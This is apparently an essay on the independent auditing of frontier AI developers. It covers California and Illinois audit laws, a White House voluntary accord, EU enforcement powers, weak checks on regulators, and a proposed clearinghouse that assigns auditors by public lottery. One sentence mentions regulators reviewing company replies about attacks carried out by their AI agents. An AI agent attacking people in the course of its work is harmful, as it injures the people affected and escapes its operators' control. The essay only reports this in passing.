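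Under an early version of SB 813, courts would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved body had certified its model, as CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows. This would have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the enacted version, a court can consider an audit but need not accept it as proof. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, as the source of an earlier version of the bill, so Fathom is not a neutral supporter of the idea.

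Neither California law requires a developer to hire an auditor, though the state does have rules for auditors. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that California has no equivalent of Illinois's audit duty. Illinois requires audits but sets few rules for the people who conduct them. A state that required audits and also regulated auditors well would have a much stronger system.

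### The White House accord and the EU's powers

The September 29 accord also calls for audits, but as a promise by the companies. Its formal name is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball). The leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it, as did OpenAI's president. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to adopt internal controls, work with an independent external auditor, and set up a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports.

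A board committee could make the audits more useful because directors can overrule the managers an auditor criticises. An auditor who reports only to those managers can expect little support. But the directors also work for the company's shareholders, and the accord lets the company choose its auditor. Trump said about ten people would join a committee to "watch over the whole enterprise" and that he would consult the industry before naming someone to oversee the agreement.

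He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Competitors have a reason to expose each other's failures, but they also share an interest in avoiding regulation. They could collude, as Hurwicz's guards can by agreeing to split the treasure they are guarding. According to the accord, it may "make sense to codify these steps" later. Until then, a company that ignores the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, which is hard to predict and may have nothing to do with safety.

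The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand access to models, order changes and impose fines, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The law firm CMS reported that under the draft rules for evaluating models, the Commission could ask for source code, model weights and access to the computers that run the model. The final rules took effect on August 10. According to Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), they cover how the Commission chooses independent experts, and they let a company see its case file and answer preliminary findings before any fine.

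These safeguards mostly protect companies from unfair treatment by the Commission and do less for anyone who suspects it of being too lenient. As of early December, the Commission was still considering OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies about attacks by their agents and had not announced a formal investigation of either company. No completed case yet shows how it will use its powers, or how much it will explain if it decides not to use them.

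### Who checks the agencies

It makes sense to place most duties on developers, because they create the risk and know the most about it. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), describes SB 53 as a system in which the state trusts companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, and public bodies then verify the companies' claims. But the law provides few ways to verify the public bodies' own work.

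The Illinois Act gives a developer 72 hours to report a serious incident to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both offices must review the report, but the Act sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require them to give reasons if they take no action. None of these state laws requires an agency to log its meetings with companies or sets a penalty for an official who spares a friend or harasses an enemy.

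Older laws already restrain public agencies, so this gap is narrower than it looks from the AI laws alone. For example, anyone can request an agency's records. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that SB 53 exempts incident reports from such requests, and Illinois has a similar exemption. These exemptions cover documents that companies, their employees and their auditors produce, but not an agency's own calendar or written procedures. Officials can often withhold internal advice on other grounds. A reporter could probably find out that an agency had met a company six times and then closed its case, but she could not read the incident report that would show whether closing it was reasonable.

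Ombudsmen and inspectors general can sometimes read such files on the public's behalf, but they usually can't make anyone act on their findings. For example, a journalist asked the European Commission for text messages between its president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the head of the drug company Pfizer. In January 2022 the European Ombudsman criticised the Commission for not asking the president's office to look for text messages, but could only recommend a proper search. In May 2025 an EU court annulled the Commission's refusal of a separate request from The New York Times, because the Commission had not plausibly explained why it did not have the messages. A ruling can't recover messages that nobody kept, so officials who must disclose records also need to be required to make and keep them.

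Courts can give orders, but they protect companies from harsh overseers better than they protect the public from lenient ones. Anthropic could challenge the Pentagon's label because the label harmed it. A company won't challenge an agency's leniency toward it, and outsiders seldom can. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges should not normally review a federal agency's decision not to enforce a law. Illinois's Act likewise allows only the attorney general to sue over violations.

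Legislators control agencies' budgets and can question officials in public, but they need enough information to know what to ask. Under California's SB 53, officials may pass incident reports to the Legislature but don't have to, so they can decide whether the lawmakers who supervise them see the evidence. Illinois lawmakers will get a yearly report from 2029, but it will give only anonymised totals for incidents. If the state acted on six of twelve incident reports, and the six it ignored all came from one company, lawmakers could not learn that from the totals.

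A legislature could fix this cheaply by having its own auditors read everything the agency received and compare how it treated each company. The auditors could publish their conclusions and keep the incidents confidential, which would be a form of qualified transparency. California's State Auditor can already examine agencies' confidential records, usually at the Legislature's request. The main obstacle is political, because a majority that supports the governor may prefer not to request an audit.

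### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

The day before the White House accord, the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, proposed a way to stop AI companies from choosing their own auditors. Its memo, *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), calls for a federal body that would accredit and supervise auditors, collect fees from the industry, and assign auditors to developers. The memo points out that buyers of cars, toys and medicines don't have to rely on the manufacturer's word, whereas AI safety claims still depend on tests by the companies themselves or by outsiders they select.

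The evidence from Gujarat supports assigning auditors neutrally and paying them centrally, but auditors there also faced repeat inspections to check their work and could earn bonuses for accuracy. Repeat inspections aren't among the memo's four main recommendations, though government supervision of audit firms could include them. Without such checks, an auditor would have less reason to please its client but no extra reason to work hard.

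The industry fees would also be optional. If companies could avoid the scheme by not paying, those with the most to hide would be the most likely to stay out. Congress could address this by requiring companies to join before releasing the largest models. Alternatively, it could bar federal agencies from buying AI from nonmembers, although companies with few government customers might not mind.

A harder problem is that the clearinghouse would itself be a federal body. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, have made agencies less independent, and that this is a reason to rely on private auditors under federal supervision. But a president who could direct the clearinghouse could send the strictest auditor to a company he disliked and the most lenient to one he favored. He could abuse this power more easily than the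 power to fine companies, because each assignment would look routine.

A public lottery would make that kind of abuse much easier to detect. Suppose six auditors are qualified to examine a company and one is known to be lenient. A fair draw would have a 1 in 216 chance of giving the company that auditor three years in a row. If the clearinghouse published every assignment, outsiders could notice the pattern without seeing any confidential test result. The clearinghouse would sometimes have to override the lottery because an auditor lacked the right skills or had invested in a competitor, but it could publish those exceptions and the reasons.

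There may be fewer than six qualified auditors. After working on the report *Trust but Verify*, one contributor went to Anthropic, another to OpenAI and a third to California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports under SB 53. These moves were not improper, but they suggest how small the field is and show how hard it would be to find auditors with no ties to the companies or the agencies. The contributors also included a member of Transluce, which evaluates AI models and might benefit from the stronger system of outside assessment that the report recommends.

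### Costs and missing standards

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. The most basic audit in Brundage and colleagues' plan would cost at most about 0.1% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that Illinois's audit rule covers. Cost is a bigger concern for small auditors, who would have to pay registration fees, store documents for ten years and keep up with different rules in each state. If these costs drove specialists out, developers would have fewer auditors to choose from, and most of those left might be large firms with other business to protect.

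Overseeing auditors also costs money. California plans to pay for its register of auditors with fees from the auditors, and Illinois will divide its agency's costs among the large developers. These fees are compulsory, so a developer can't punish a strict agency by taking its business elsewhere. But a register costs little compared with repeating audits, and neither state has committed to repeating them.

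The lack of technical standards is a more serious problem. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but no such standards exist for the safety of advanced AI. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* notes that the only widely recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one that NIST published in 2023. The group helped lawmakers with these bills and wants more like them, so it has an interest in presenting the gap as one states should fill. AB 1405 requires auditors to follow recognised standards only "to the extent appropriate standards are available."

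Illinois's audits become compulsory on January 1, 2028, which is also California's deadline for deciding which auditors deserve approval. California's register opens a year later. The first compulsory audits may therefore set the standard, whatever their quality, and developers will have chosen the auditors.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits work best against a defined set of expectations, and she considered California's laws a small step towards one. OpenAI said it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationwide. A national rule would spare auditors from following several sets of requirements. If it were weaker than the strictest state's rule, it might also suit OpenAI, which would itself be assessed.

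Auditors should be modest about their conclusions while standards are missing, but some oversight of them can begin now. Without an agreed method, a state would struggle to discipline an auditor for choosing the wrong test for biological weapons risk, but it could still discipline one for reporting tests it never ran, hiding a financial tie or claiming access it didn't have.
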